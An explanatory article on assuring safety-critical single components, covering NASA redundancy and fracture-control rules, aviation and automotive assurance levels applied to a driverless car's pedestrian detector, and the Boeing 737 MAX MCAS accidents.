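# Assurance for single components whose failure is catastrophic in AI-enabled systems

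## What is a must-work function, and how does it differ from a redundant part?

Safety engineering tries to keep machines from killing people or wrecking themselves and their surroundings. Much of the work is deciding which components need the most care. A car with two tail lights can lose a bulb without much harm. But if a single nut holds a helicopter's rotor on, that nut is a critical single component, because its failure alone is enough to cause a catastrophe. Engineers therefore design it with wide margins, control how the factory makes it and inspect it often. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that such a component will do what safety requires of it.

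Some critical components now contain artificial intelligence. For example, the part of a driverless car that recognises pedestrians is usually a machine-learning component, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It is unsettled whether the old ways of assuring a nut or a circuit also work for such a part. Discussing this requires some older terms, many of which NASA, the US space agency, has set out for the engineers who write its flight software.

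NASA's software safety guidebook (2004) defines a hazard as a situation that could cause or contribute to a mishap. It grades hazards by how severe the mishap would be, and the highest grade, catastrophic, includes death, permanent disability and loss of the entire system. A component has failed when it cannot do its job to the standard its design requires. Failure does not always create danger. A car that will not start has failed but is safe. A component can also fail without breaking. A pedestrian detector that has full power and shows no error has still failed if it reports an empty road when someone is standing in it. Under NASA's *Single Failure Tolerance* requirement for crewed spacecraft, engineers must plan both for software that stops producing output and for software that keeps running but behaves incorrectly.

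A single point of failure is a part with no backup, whose failure stops the whole system. Not all of them are dangerous; the only printer in an office is one example. The usual remedy is redundancy, which means providing more than one way to perform a function. Engineers then count how many failures the system can survive. A one-failure-tolerant system survives one failure but not two, and NASA notes that a single computer tolerates none. In 2004, NASA wanted catastrophic hazards to stay under control after two failures, which meant three independent controls. Its newer requirement for crewed spacecraft requires tolerance of at least one failure, and the safety analysis of each design determines whether more is needed.

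### Must-work and must-not-work functions

A must-work function is one whose absence when it is needed creates a hazard. NASA reserves the term for functions that protect people from harm, such as maintaining the vacuum in an experiment that would release toxic gas without it. A must-not-work function is one that creates a hazard by operating when it shouldn't. For example, an experiment may produce only scientific data, whose loss hurts nobody, but have a power supply that could shock a technician by coming on during maintenance. That experiment has no must-work function, but switching on the power is a must-not-work function. According to the guidebook, system specifications often miss such cases because they usually record only what happens when a function is missing.

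A function can be both must-work and must-not-work. A spacecraft launches with its solar arrays folded inside the fairing, the shell around the nose of the rocket, and has to unfold them once the fairing is gone. If the flight software never starts the deployment, the craft has no lasting source of power. If the software starts it too early, the arrays push open inside the fairing. NASA's *Software Safety Analysis*, a chapter of the agency's software handbook, uses deployment as its running example, classes it as both kinds of function, and notes that this is not unusual.

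A function can be must-work at one time and must-not-work at another. In the 2004 guidebook, opening a furnace door is a must-work function when somebody has to change the sample, and a must-not-work function when the furnace is at full heat. A rocket motor must not ignite while it is in the Space Shuttle's cargo bay, but must ignite later.

How broadly to define a function is a matter of judgement. In NASA's example of a spacecraft that has to hold its orientation, "maintain attitude control" is too broad, because it covers guidance, thrusters and tank pressure, with too many sensors and commands to analyse at once. "Operate the pressure relief valve" is too narrow, because the analyst has to list the same sensors again for each neighbouring function. "Maintain tank pressure" is about right. By the same reasoning, "drive safely" would be far too broad as a function of a car, but "brake for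 a pedestrian" looks workable.

An imaginary driverless car with automatic emergency braking must brake for a pedestrian, but must not brake hard without cause when a lorry is behind it, because the lorry's driver may be unable to stop in time. Emergency braking is therefore both must-work and must-not-work, like the deployment of the solar arrays, but the car has the harder problem. The spacecraft has plain signals to show which label applies: wires that break when the fairing comes away, and a power unit that rejects the deployment commands unless the vehicle is already in its preparation state. The car has no such signals, because whether hard braking is necessary or dangerous depends on whether a person is in the road, which is what the detector is there to determine.

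### A function and the parts that provide it

"Must-work" describes a function, while "redundant" describes how the design provides it, so a must-work function can have backups. Braking for a pedestrian is a must-work function whether a car has one detector or five. If the car has five and any of them can apply the brakes, nobody dies because one detector fails to respond. If the car has only one, that failure can kill someone, so the detector is a critical single component. Redundancy also doesn't show that a function is important, since unimportant parts can be duplicated too.

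Whether a part is redundant also depends on which hazard it guards against, because NASA prescribes opposite arrangements for the two kinds of function. Must-work functions get parallel paths, any one of which can do the job. Must-not-work functions get inhibits in series, which are barriers, such as open switches, that must all be removed before the function can operate. On the spacecraft in the handbook, one electronic switch sits on each side of the power feed to the deployment motors' controller, and both must close before the arrays can move. The second switch is a backup against early deployment, but for on-time deployment it only adds another part that can stick.

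The same goes for the logic that triggers a function. NASA tells analysts to be suspicious of a fault response that any one of several conditions can trigger, since each condition adds a way to start something that must not start. But if a transition requires several conditions at once, any unmet condition can block something that must happen.

### The braking example in numbers

To illustrate the size of the trade-off with invented figures, suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in the car's path with probability 0.01 and signals for hard braking on a clear stretch of motorway with probability 0.001. A car with only this detector has the same two error rates.

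If the car has a second detector and either one can apply the brakes, the car fails to brake for a pedestrian only if both detectors miss them, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. It brakes falsely if either detector gives a false alarm, which has probability 1 − 0.999², just under 0.002. If the designers instead require both detectors to agree, one miss prevents braking, so the chance of a miss rises to 1 − 0.99², about 0.02, while the chance of false braking falls to 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

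With three detectors, the car can take a majority vote, so it misses the pedestrian only when at least two detectors do. Exactly two can miss in three ways, each with probability 0.01² × 0.99, and all three miss with probability 0.01³, for a total of 0.000298. The same calculation with 0.001 in place of 0.01 gives a false-braking probability of about 0.000003.

| Arrangement | Misses a pedestrian | Brakes falsely |
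|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Two detectors, either may brake | 0.0001 | about 0.002 |
| Two detectors, both must agree | about 0.02 | 0.000001 |
| Three detectors, two must agree | about 0.0003 | about 0.000003 |

Voting beats the single detector in both columns, which neither pair does, but it is not the best in either column and needs an extra detector. NASA counts two-out-of-three voting as tolerant of one failure; tolerating two would require five detectors and a majority of three. All of these figures assume independence, meaning that one detector's failure does not make another's more likely, but detectors trained on similar data may well miss the same pedestrian.

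When either detector may brake, the pair has an excellent miss rate, but either detector alone can wrongly stop the car in front of the lorry. Adding the second detector meant that one detector missing the pedestrian was no longer enough to kill them, but it also added another critical single component for the lorry hazard. If the detectors were spacecraft software, this arrangement would also break a rule in NASA's *Safety-Critical Software Design Requirements* that no single software event or action may initiate an identified hazard.

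The two columns also refer to different occasions, and clear road is far more common than a pedestrian in the way. If the car meets a thousand clear stretches for every pedestrian, a single detector brakes falsely once on average over that distance. The either-may-brake pair brakes falsely twice and misses an average of 0.0001 pedestrians. With voting, the false brakings drop to 0.003. Most false brakings would presumably do no harm, since there is not always a lorry close behind. How many are worth accepting to avoid one miss depends on how often a lorry is close behind and how bad each collision would be, neither of which is in the table.

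Designers can sometimes avoid this trade-off when there is enough time to check an alarm and to recover from a false one. In one of NASA's examples, a spacecraft shuts off the cabin's oxygen feed when two of three smoke detectors report fire for five consecutive cycles. Requiring two detectors to agree protects against a single faulty one, and waiting five cycles protects against noise. The oxygen feed is itself a must-work function, so a false alarm disables something the crew needs to live. But the crew has an hour and a half before the lack of oxygen injures them, which is long enough to put on suits and restart the flow by hand. The car doesn't have that much time, because waiting five cycles to confirm a pedestrian uses up stopping distance, and a mistaken hard stop can't be undone once the lorry has hit the car.

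### When redundant parts share a component

Even if the three detectors fail independently, something else in the chain may still be a single point of failure. NASA's *Software Safety-Critical Requirements* warns against routing a redundant communication path through a single component. The handbook chapter on safety analysis gives the example of three controllers for explosive charges that all get their commands through the same network switch. If the switch fails, the spacecraft loses the use of all three. NASA describes the same problem with electrical power, where even backups of deliberately different design are useless if their supply runs through one conduit and something severs it.

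Such a component can be hard to find. In the solar-array example, deployment starts 30 seconds after two of three break wires indicate that the fairing has gone, and the hazard report describes the three wires as independent. Tracing each wire to the flight computers shows that two of them pass through the same analogue-to-digital converter. They enter on different sides of it, but the converter cannot tolerate a ground fault, so one fault could remove two of the three signals and stop the deployment. NASA concludes that the design or the hazard report has to change. A network switch also carries two of the wires, but this is acceptable because the switch is fully redundant inside. A shared part is a problem only if one fault in it can reach both paths.

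A shared part can cause most of the failures in a system that relies on voting. Suppose the car's three detectors, with their combined miss rate of 0.0003, all draw power from one supply, which has a 0.001 probability of being dead when a pedestrian appears. The car now misses the pedestrian with a probability of about 0.0013, more than four times the earlier figure, and the supply accounts for roughly three quarters of it. A fourth and fifth detector would hardly help, since the rate cannot fall below 0.001 unless the supply improves. The power supply is the critical single component, and engineers who gave it a low assurance level (the grade that sets how rigorously they must develop and check a part) because it is "only" a supply would have put their effort into the wrong parts.

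Software can play the same role, and more easily, because it can store several commands as one sequence and remove every inhibit in a single action. The solar-array deployment sequence closes both switches. A test command also closes both at once, and the engineers keep it out of every on-board sequence and out of the ground software's command database. NASA does not ban such combined commands, which let operators recover quickly from trouble and reduce the number of commands a person can get wrong. Analysts have to find every sequence that affects the inhibits, including test scripts and automatic fault responses, and check what can trigger it and what conditions must hold before it runs.

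The voter in the car deserves the same suspicion. Three good detectors may report to one piece of software that counts their votes, and if it miscounts, the car hits the pedestrian or stops for no reason. NASA cites a study of an experimental aircraft in which the control software ran flawlessly and every software problem found in testing came from errors in the redundancy management system.

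## What do engineers do when a critical part cannot be duplicated?

Unlike a spacecraft's computers, its hull cannot have a spare that takes over when it breaks. Neither can a propellant tank, a helicopter's rotor mast or the steel vessel around a reactor core. Engineers therefore have to justify relying on the single part.

NASA's human-rating requirements, which a spacecraft must meet before it carries people, allow for critical parts that cannot be duplicated. NASA (2023), a standard that copies the technical requirements unchanged from an earlier directive, NPR 8705.2, exempts the primary structure, the walls of pressure vessels and pressurised lines from the one-failure rule, provided that "approved standards and margins are implemented that account for the absence of failure tolerance". Other catastrophic hazards can get the same exemption only if the director of the Johnson Space Center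 and NASA's technical authorities, who oversee projects independently of the people running them, all agree.

NASA does not let designers count emergency equipment as a backup. A fire can overwhelm a fire extinguisher, and by the time the crew needs a launch escape system, the rocket is already lost. Designers also can't simply add redundancy wherever it fits, because the extra mass, power and complexity can make the whole spacecraft less safe.

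When a critical part cannot be duplicated, space engineers use an approach called design for minimum risk, which controls a hazard through the part's own properties, such as its strength and material. Standards from an international space safety association (IAASS, 2018) and Europe's space standards body (ECSS, 2009) both list this approach alongside failure tolerance. NASA suggests stricter safety factors in design, special process controls in the factory, accelerated life tests, mandatory government inspections, and making sure the people who build the part know how important it is.

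### Fracture control, step by step

Fracture control, which aims to stop cracks from causing catastrophes, is a detailed example. NASA's *Fracture Control Requirements for Spaceflight Hardware* (2024) starts by classifying every part as fracture critical unless its developer can show that no flaw could credibly make it fail during its life, or that its failure would not be catastrophic. If there is any doubt, the part stays in this class, and pressure vessels always belong to it. Insulation blankets and enclosed circuit boards are usually exempt because cracks could not credibly make them fail.

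Redundancy or containment can keep a part out of the critical class. NASA calls a joint fail-safe, and sets less demanding requirements for it, if it has several load paths and the others can safely carry the load after any one breaks. With containment, a housing catches the pieces of a broken part.

For the parts that remain, the analyst assumes that a crack already exists, even if inspectors found none. The assumed crack is the largest that inspection could have missed, in the worst place and at the worst angle.

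Inspection therefore determines the crack assumed at the start of the calculation. Inspectors use methods that don't damage the part, such as X-rays, ultrasound, a fluorescent liquid that seeps into cracks, and eddy currents, which a coil induces in the metal and a crack disturbs. NASA wants the assumed crack to be one that inspection finds at least 90 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence.

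*NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) describes a common way to test an inspector against that figure. The inspector examines 29 cracks of about the same size, mixed in with uncracked specimens, and has to find all 29. Someone who finds only 90 per cent of such cracks would pass with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. Because this is just under 5 per cent, a pass is good evidence that the inspector finds more than 90 per cent. With 28 cracks the probability would be 0.052, slightly above the 5 per cent limit.

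Testing every inspector is expensive, so NASA also publishes standard crack sizes that most trained inspectors should be able to find. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* lists some of them for aluminium plates, from an edition of NASA's inspection standard that the agency has since replaced. The standard surface crack is about 2.5 mm long and 1.3 mm deep for eddy currents, and about 3.8 mm long and 1.9 mm deep for the fluorescent liquid.

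Engineers next estimate how the crack will grow. It gets slightly bigger each time the load rises and falls. A standard approximation, the Paris law, gives the growth per cycle as C(ΔK)ᵐ, where C and m are constants that engineers measure for the material. ΔK describes how much the stress around the crack's tip varies over a cycle, and it is proportional to the stress range times the square root of the crack's size. The crack therefore grows faster as it gets bigger, until the part can no longer carry its load. NASA requires the part to survive four service lives, each of which includes manufacture, testing and transport as well as flight.

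An example with invented figures shows what the factor of four does. Suppose m is 4 and the part breaks when the crack is 20 mm deep. Growth per cycle is then proportional to the square of the depth, and the part's life is proportional to 1/a − 1/20, where a is the starting depth in millimetres. Suppose also that the part lasts 60,000 cycles from a starting depth of 1.25 mm and has a service life of 10,000 cycles. The factor of four requires 40,000 cycles, so the part passes. If the inspection could reliably find only cracks at least 2.5 mm deep, the life would be 28,000 cycles. The part would no longer meet the requirement, but it would still last nearly three times its service life. If the stress range were also 10 per cent higher than the analyst thought, growth per cycle would rise by almost half. Even with both of these serious errors, the part would last about 19,000 cycles, nearly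 twice its service life.

NASA chose the factor to allow for such mistakes. Measurements of crack growth vary widely, and analysts use average values, not pessimistic ones. Small errors in the stress also cause large errors in the growth rate. A part that is loaded only once gets a factor of 1.4 on its resistance to fracture instead. Some alloys can also crack under a steady load, and for these the analyst has to show that the stress at the crack's tip stays below the level at which such cracking begins.

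All this depends on understanding the material. NASA considers the analysis of composites, such as carbon fibre set in resin, too undeveloped to certify flight hardware without a test programme. The developer deliberately damages small samples and tests them, then moves on to larger pieces and finally to full-scale hardware. The developer must explain any result that differs from the prediction.

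The remaining steps make sure the part that flies matches the one in the calculation. Each fracture-critical part gets a serial number, or another form of identification where that is impractical, and a full history of its materials, processing, loads and repairs. Its drawing marks it as fracture critical. Fracture-critical bolts that have passed inspection must be kept separate from other bolts. A board of specialists approves the plan at the start and the summary report at the end. If inspectors find a crack and the project wants to fly the part anyway, the analyst has to redo the calculation with the largest plausible crack, the fastest growth and the weakest material.

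NASA lets projects propose other methods for much of this, but not for the rules on default classification, flaw screening, traceability and materials. A project may sometimes argue that good process control in the factory limits the size of flaws, but NASA calls this unusual and the board has to approve it.

### An error in the crack sizes

For about fifty years, NASA's standard crack sizes were less cautious than the agency believed. A 2022 review traced several of them to a 1973 study by C. R. Bishop of Rockwell, a Space Shuttle contractor. For each inspection method, five to seven inspectors looked for 420 cracks in aluminium specimens. Parker and colleagues explain that the makers had etched the specimens with chemicals, which made many of the cracks easier to see. Every specimen had cracks, so nobody could measure false alarms.

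Bishop also had too few cracks of any one size, so he pooled different sizes. One eddy-current group ran from 0.4 mm to 4.5 mm deep, so detecting deep cracks counted as evidence about shallow ones. NASA's *NDE Survey Examines the Origin of Detectable Flaw Sizes* (2022) adds that the study contained a key mathematical error and that some of the standard sizes came from undocumented engineering judgement.

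Yet NASA reports no failures from using these sizes. The other margins may well have made up for the error, as they do in the example above, and most parts presumably never had a crack of the assumed size in the worst place. NASA may also have been lucky, since it has not flown many spacecraft. Fracture control doesn't depend on any one number being right, which is a large part of its appeal.

### Helicopters and reactors

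American and European aviation rules define a helicopter's "critical parts" as those whose failure could be catastrophic and which have characteristics that the manufacturer must control to keep them sound. The rule is meant for parts like the nut that holds on the rotor. The manufacturer has to list its critical parts, identify the characteristics that matter, such as a dimension or a surface treatment, work out which manufacturing steps affect them, and control changes to those steps. Separate fatigue rules lead to inspection intervals or retirement times, and a part that reaches its retirement time comes off the helicopter even if it looks perfect.

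This approach puts more weight than fracture control does on keeping production the same. A spacecraft may be one of a handful, but a factory can make the same helicopter part for decades. In that time, a supplier may well change a cutting tool or coolant without realising that the change affects how long the part lasts.

The reactor pressure vessel is an even harder case for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. If the vessel burst, there might be nothing left to hold the emergency cooling water. The regulator puts such parts in a "highest reliability" category and expects an especially strong safety case (the structured argument that the plant is acceptably safe) for them. The operator has to show that the vessel is as free of defects as possible and that it could tolerate defects if it had them. Operating history can't provide enough evidence, because the world's reactors have not run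 long enough to demonstrate such a low failure rate. The regulator regards this as a demanding way to argue for safety, so designers have good reason to look for another way first.

Neutrons from the core also make a reactor vessel's steel more brittle over time. Operators keep samples of the steel inside the vessel and occasionally take some out to break in a laboratory. The samples usually sit closer to the core than the wall does, so they age faster and indicate how brittle the wall will be years later.

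### What a learned component has in place of a backup

All three regimes compensate for the missing backup in much the same ways. The table shows what would be available to the makers of the driverless car if it had only one pedestrian detector and they wanted to treat that detector like a pressure vessel.

| What replaces the backup | Metal part | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Understood failure physics | A measured law of crack growth | No counterpart |
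| Margin | Four service lives, extra strength | Weak: lower speeds, simpler roads |
| Detectable flaws | Inspection finds most cracks above a known size | Weak: tests find examples of errors |
| Controlled manufacture | Certified material, fixed processes, serial numbers | Good: recorded data and code, identical copies |
| Life limit | Retirement after a calculated time | Weak: expiry dates and retesting |

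The most important gap is the missing physics. Engineers can follow every multiplication inside the detector, but they have no law for predicting from its training data which pedestrians it will miss. For a metal part, the law of crack growth also supports the other rows of the table. Engineers use it to work out how small a crack inspectors need to find, how much margin a given error uses up and when to retire the part. Without a similar law, the detector's makers can still test it and limit its use, but they have to choose those limits largely by judgement.

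Inspection also provides less assurance for an object detector than for a mechanical part, though the reason is less obvious. Bigger cracks are generally both more dangerous and easier to find, so an inspection that reliably finds cracks of one size will generally find the worse ones too. A detector's more dangerous errors aren't necessarily easier to find. It might recognise a child 60 metres away and miss an adult pushing a bicycle at 15 metres. Testers can find many such errors, but this doesn't limit how bad the remaining ones are. A fracture analyst can assume the worst flaw in the worst place, but testers can't do the same for a detector because nobody knows how to work out what that flaw would be.

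If a pedestrian detector passed the equivalent of the 29-crack test by finding 29 out of 29 pedestrians, its makers could be 95 per cent confident that it finds at least 90 per cent of pedestrians like those in the test. That is good enough for cracks, because a missed crack of that size should take at least four service lives to break the part. But a car can hit a missed pedestrian within seconds, so the detector would need a far lower miss rate, and showing that would take far more tests.

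This also makes the evidence for the detector different from the evidence for a part that might crack. In NASA's standard fracture calculations, which are deterministic, engineers assume a crack and show that the part survives it. NASA accepts probabilistic arguments only case by case, but nearly all the evidence for the detector would be probabilistic.

The detector has margins, but they are hard to measure. At a lower speed, the car has more time to stop and the camera takes more pictures of the pedestrian. The extra pictures help a lot if the detector misses people at random. If it misses this person because of an unusual coat, it may miss them in every picture, and then the extra time does not help. The detector's own confidence score cannot replace a measured margin, since a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Engineers can work out how much extra load a bracket will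 take, but they have no equivalent way to determine how much more unusual a coat can be before the detector fails.

The detector does best in manufacture. Its makers can record the training data, code and settings, and check that every car runs exactly the version that passed the tests. No forge can make copies that exact. But a flaw in one car's detector is in all of them. The helicopter rules also require the manufacturer to know which characteristics matter. For the detector, these might include how many people in wheelchairs appear in the night-time images, but nobody can say how many are enough. Changes are also harder to control. A mechanic can often polish out a scratch without altering the rest of the part, but retraining the detector to correct one mistake can change its answers to other images, so the makers in effect have a new part to assure.

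The detector doesn't wear out, but the streets change, as when people start riding new kinds of scooter in the road. The makers can set an expiry date and retest the detector on recent recordings, but unlike the steel samples in a reactor, the recordings show only changes that have already happened. NASA also uses a fleet leader, an article that is used more than the rest so that it shows problems first. A test car that drives far more than customers' cars could do some of this, because it would meet more rare situations early. But a metal part that has been through more load cycles shows wear that the others will develop later. The test car has only driven on more streets, so a customer may still be the first to meet a situation that the detector gets wrong.

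A composite part is probably a better model for the detector than a metal one, because theory alone is not good enough for composites either. The detector's makers could copy the approach by testing it on deliberately difficult images, then with dummies on a test track, and then on public roads with a safety driver. This would be worth doing, but composite engineers have a fairly good idea of what damage to inflict, such as a dent from a dropped tool or a gap between layers. The detector's makers would have to guess which conditions might make it fail, and they could easily leave out one that later causes a death.

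## How is the level of assurance for a component decided?

No manufacturer can afford crash tests, track tests and months of supervised driving for every part of a vehicle, so engineers decide how much evidence each part needs by working out what would happen if it failed. Aviation has some of the most developed rules for this.

### The worse the effect, the rarer it must be

In the United States, section 25.1309 of the aviation regulations covers the systems on large airliners. Its current wording comes from *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule that took effect in September 2024. Manufacturers must identify each "failure condition", such as losing the flight controls, and grade it by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The worse the effect, the less often the condition may occur. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance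 that accompanies the rule, gives figures for each grade. The last column below shows the matching development assurance level (DAL), which comes from the industry's own guidelines.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | B |
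| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s estimated that a severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours and that the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. They therefore wanted all system failures combined to cause fewer than one such accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every probability was impractical, so they assumed for convenience, without counting, that the aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing the limit equally among them allowed each condition less than one occurrence in a billion flight hours.

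The FAA also describes a catastrophic condition in words, as one that nobody expects to occur in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. This description can be stricter than the numerical limit. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, a condition with a probability of one in a billion per hour would occur 0.06 times on average, but a hundred such conditions would cause an average of six crashes. The FAA does not treat its figures as targets for the accident rate, and it does not accept a low calculated probability if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

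Meeting the figure is also not enough if one failure can cause the catastrophe. Manufacturers have to assume that any single part will fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. They cannot get approval for a lone valve by calculating that it fails once in 10 billion hours. The rule does not cover the airframe, which has its own fatigue requirements. But for most structural parts inside a system, such as a rod in the flight controls, a good crack analysis is not enough, because something other than a crack could break the part. The FAA lets a manufacturer disregard a failure if any experienced person would agree that it simply would not happen, but the manufacturer cannot use probability calculations to argue this.

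The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) advised that single failures should not prevent a safe flight and landing long before this ban became law. The earlier wording of the binding text, which appears in LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations*, required only that any condition preventing a safe flight and landing be extremely improbable.

A component's level of assurance depends heavily on what counts as a single failure. The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If one leak could disable two pumps, the loss of both is a single failure. The same is true if nobody knows whether a leak could disable both, because the manufacturer has to prove independence.

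A backup can also fail without anyone noticing, and the 2024 rule added limits for this. Suppose a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which can stay hidden for several flights. In one of the FAA's examples, the hidden failure is present with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The working part may then fail no more than about once in a million hours, since the two multiply to one in a billion. If the working part fails ten times as often, the hidden failure must be ten times rarer. The same reasoning would apply to a driverless car whose second pedestrian detector is behind a misted lens. Unless the car checks for misting, it may drive for weeks on one detector.

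### Why design errors get a level and not a probability

Figures like these suit parts that wear out or break at random, because engineers can run a thousand pumps and count how many stop. A design error, however, is in every copy from the first day and does nothing until particular circumstances arise. Its failure rate is the rate at which those circumstances occur, and engineers who knew the circumstances would normally correct the error instead of calculating how often it would cause a failure.

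Engineers can find errors in a simple system by testing everything it can do. The FAA accepts that in a complex system this is either impossible, because nobody can list all the states, or impractical, because there are too many. It relies instead on development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The more severe the effects of an error could be, the more rigorous this work has to be. Airbus agreed that development should be in proportion to the severity of the failures it could contribute to, in a comment included in *Appendix 1 to ED Decision 2017/015/R* (2017) from EASA, Europe's aviation regulator.

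The usual standard for software is DO-178C, which has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Levels A and B differ mainly in how many objectives someone other than the developer has to verify, which is 30 at level A and 18 at level B.

Testing also gets more thorough at higher levels. Suppose a line of code applies the brakes if a detector reports a person, the car is moving and no fault flag is set. At level C, the tests have to run every statement, and one test with all three conditions true is enough to run this one. At level B, the tests must also make each decision come out both true and false, so the engineers might add a test with all three conditions false. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes four tests: one with all three conditions true, and one for each condition with only that condition false.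 If the programmer wrote "or" where the requirement was "and", the code would pass these tests for levels C and B but fail at level A.

Software at level A has had the most thorough checking, but nobody can convert that checking into a rate of failures per hour.

### How components share a level

Most manufacturers assign levels using ARP4754, now in revision B, and its companion ARP4761, both guidelines published by SAE International, a standards body for engineers. Engineers start with a failure condition and look for everything that could cause it. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), a set of conference slides on a draft of the previous revision of ARP4754, defines a "functional failure set" as a component or group of components whose misbehaviour leads to the failure condition. The misbehaviour can be a random breakdown or the result of a design error.

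If the set behind a catastrophic condition has only one member, that member gets DAL A. If several members have to go wrong together, the guidelines allow engineers to develop either one member to level A or two members to level B, with any others developed to at least level C. A pair can therefore be A and C or B and B. For a hazardous condition, the permitted pairs are B and D or C and C. A member may also need a higher level because of something it could do on its own.

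A lone component at level A, which may seem to conflict with the ban on single failures, is usually a design that several pieces of hardware share. For example, an airliner may have three flight computers so that one can break without causing a crash. But if all three run the same program, an error in it could stop them all, so the program gets level A.

The permitted pairs are a matter of judgement. A level has no failure rate, so nobody can calculate that two level Bs are as good as an A. The reasoning for allowing them is that two separate teams are unlikely to make errors that take effect at the same moment, which holds only if the teams develop their parts separately.

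The guidelines distinguish two ways in which the members may not be independent. Two teams may write different programs from the same requirement, so an error in the requirement makes both programs wrong. Engineers can then develop the programs to level B but must treat the requirement as level A. Alternatively, two quite different functions may rely on the same software, which then needs level A. If the manufacturer cannot show either kind of independence, everything must be developed to level A. If the members could also fail together from one cause, the design violates the single-failure rule, however rigorously they are developed.

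### Splitting an ASIL in the braking example

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A, the lowest, to D. Engineers score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), for exposure, or how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (1 to 4), and for how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm (1 to 3). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

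For the driverless car, failing to detect a pedestrian could kill them, pedestrians are common in cities, and nobody is at the wheel to intervene. The hazard scores 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for difficulty of avoidance, which makes it ASIL D. False braking in front of a lorry scores the same for severity and avoidance. If a lorry is close behind much less often than pedestrians are present, exposure falls to 3 and the hazard is ASIL C.

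Under ISO 26262, engineers can split a requirement between two independent elements if each could meet it alone. ASIL D can become B plus B, C plus A, or D plus ordinary quality management. ASIL C can become B plus A, or C plus ordinary quality management. The original level stays in brackets, as in B(D), because the team integrating the two elements must still work to ASIL D. The split does not change the limits on random hardware failures in the whole system.

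Applying this to the arrangements of pedestrian detectors gives the following levels for each detector.

| Arrangement | Must brake for a pedestrian | Must not brake falsely |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | D | C |
| Two detectors, either may brake | B each | C each |
| Two detectors, both must agree | D each | B and A |
| Three detectors, two must agree | B each | B each |

If either detector can trigger braking on its own, the makers can split the ASIL D requirement to avoid missed braking but not the ASIL C requirement to avoid false braking, because one false alarm still stops the car. A detector normally has to meet the higher of its two levels, so adding the second detector lowers the level only from D to C. If both detectors must agree, the makers can split the ASIL C requirement but not the ASIL D one, because one miss prevents braking. Voting among three detectors does better, but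 ISO 26262 sets out its splits for pairs, so the makers would have to argue that the same logic extends to three. The vote-counting software is not part of any split, so it needs ASIL D.

All of these reductions require the detectors to be independent. ISO 26262 does not allow a lower level for two copies of the same software unless an analysis shows that a shared error would not defeat both, so two copies of one neural network would not qualify. The case for independence is stronger for detectors of different designs, though similar training data can weaken it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, have little doubt that diverse components make a system more reliable overall, but they consider it very difficult to determine by how much, or to be sure that diversity helps in a particular case. The second detector may therefore make the car safer without justifying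 a lower level for the first. A separate question is whether a learned detector can meet even ASIL B.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The levels also depend on the original severity grade being correct. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when this angle was too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

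On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times until the pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading from a single sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

Pushing the nose down was a must-not-work function in normal flight. Boeing graded the effect of MCAS doing it by mistake as major, two grades below catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that this grade depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would recognise the problem, pull back on the control column, readjust the tail with the switches on the column and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure for a tail that moves by itself. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions.

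Boeing had tested the failure in a simulator by making the tail move as MCAS would move it, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. On both accident flights, the false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to find one problem among several alarms, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that Boeing expected pilots to react within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

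Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development. The first version worked only at high speed, needed both a high angle and a high g-force, and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where it did not need a high g-force and could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time. The g-force condition had acted as a second inhibit, since a bad angle sensor alone could not trigger the software. Boeing removed that protection at low speed but left the grade at major.

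The policy against single failures applied only to catastrophic conditions. If Boeing had graded the effect as catastrophic, the single-sensor design would have failed, however unlikely a sensor fault was. Boeing gave it a lower grade, so one sensor was acceptable. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the grade also excused Boeing from a detailed analysis of how failures could lead to an unwanted activation, which was required only for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. Such an analysis might well have shown that one bad sensor could make MCAS activate repeatedly. The investigators concluded that, given the mistaken assumptions about pilots, the design met all the certification requirements.

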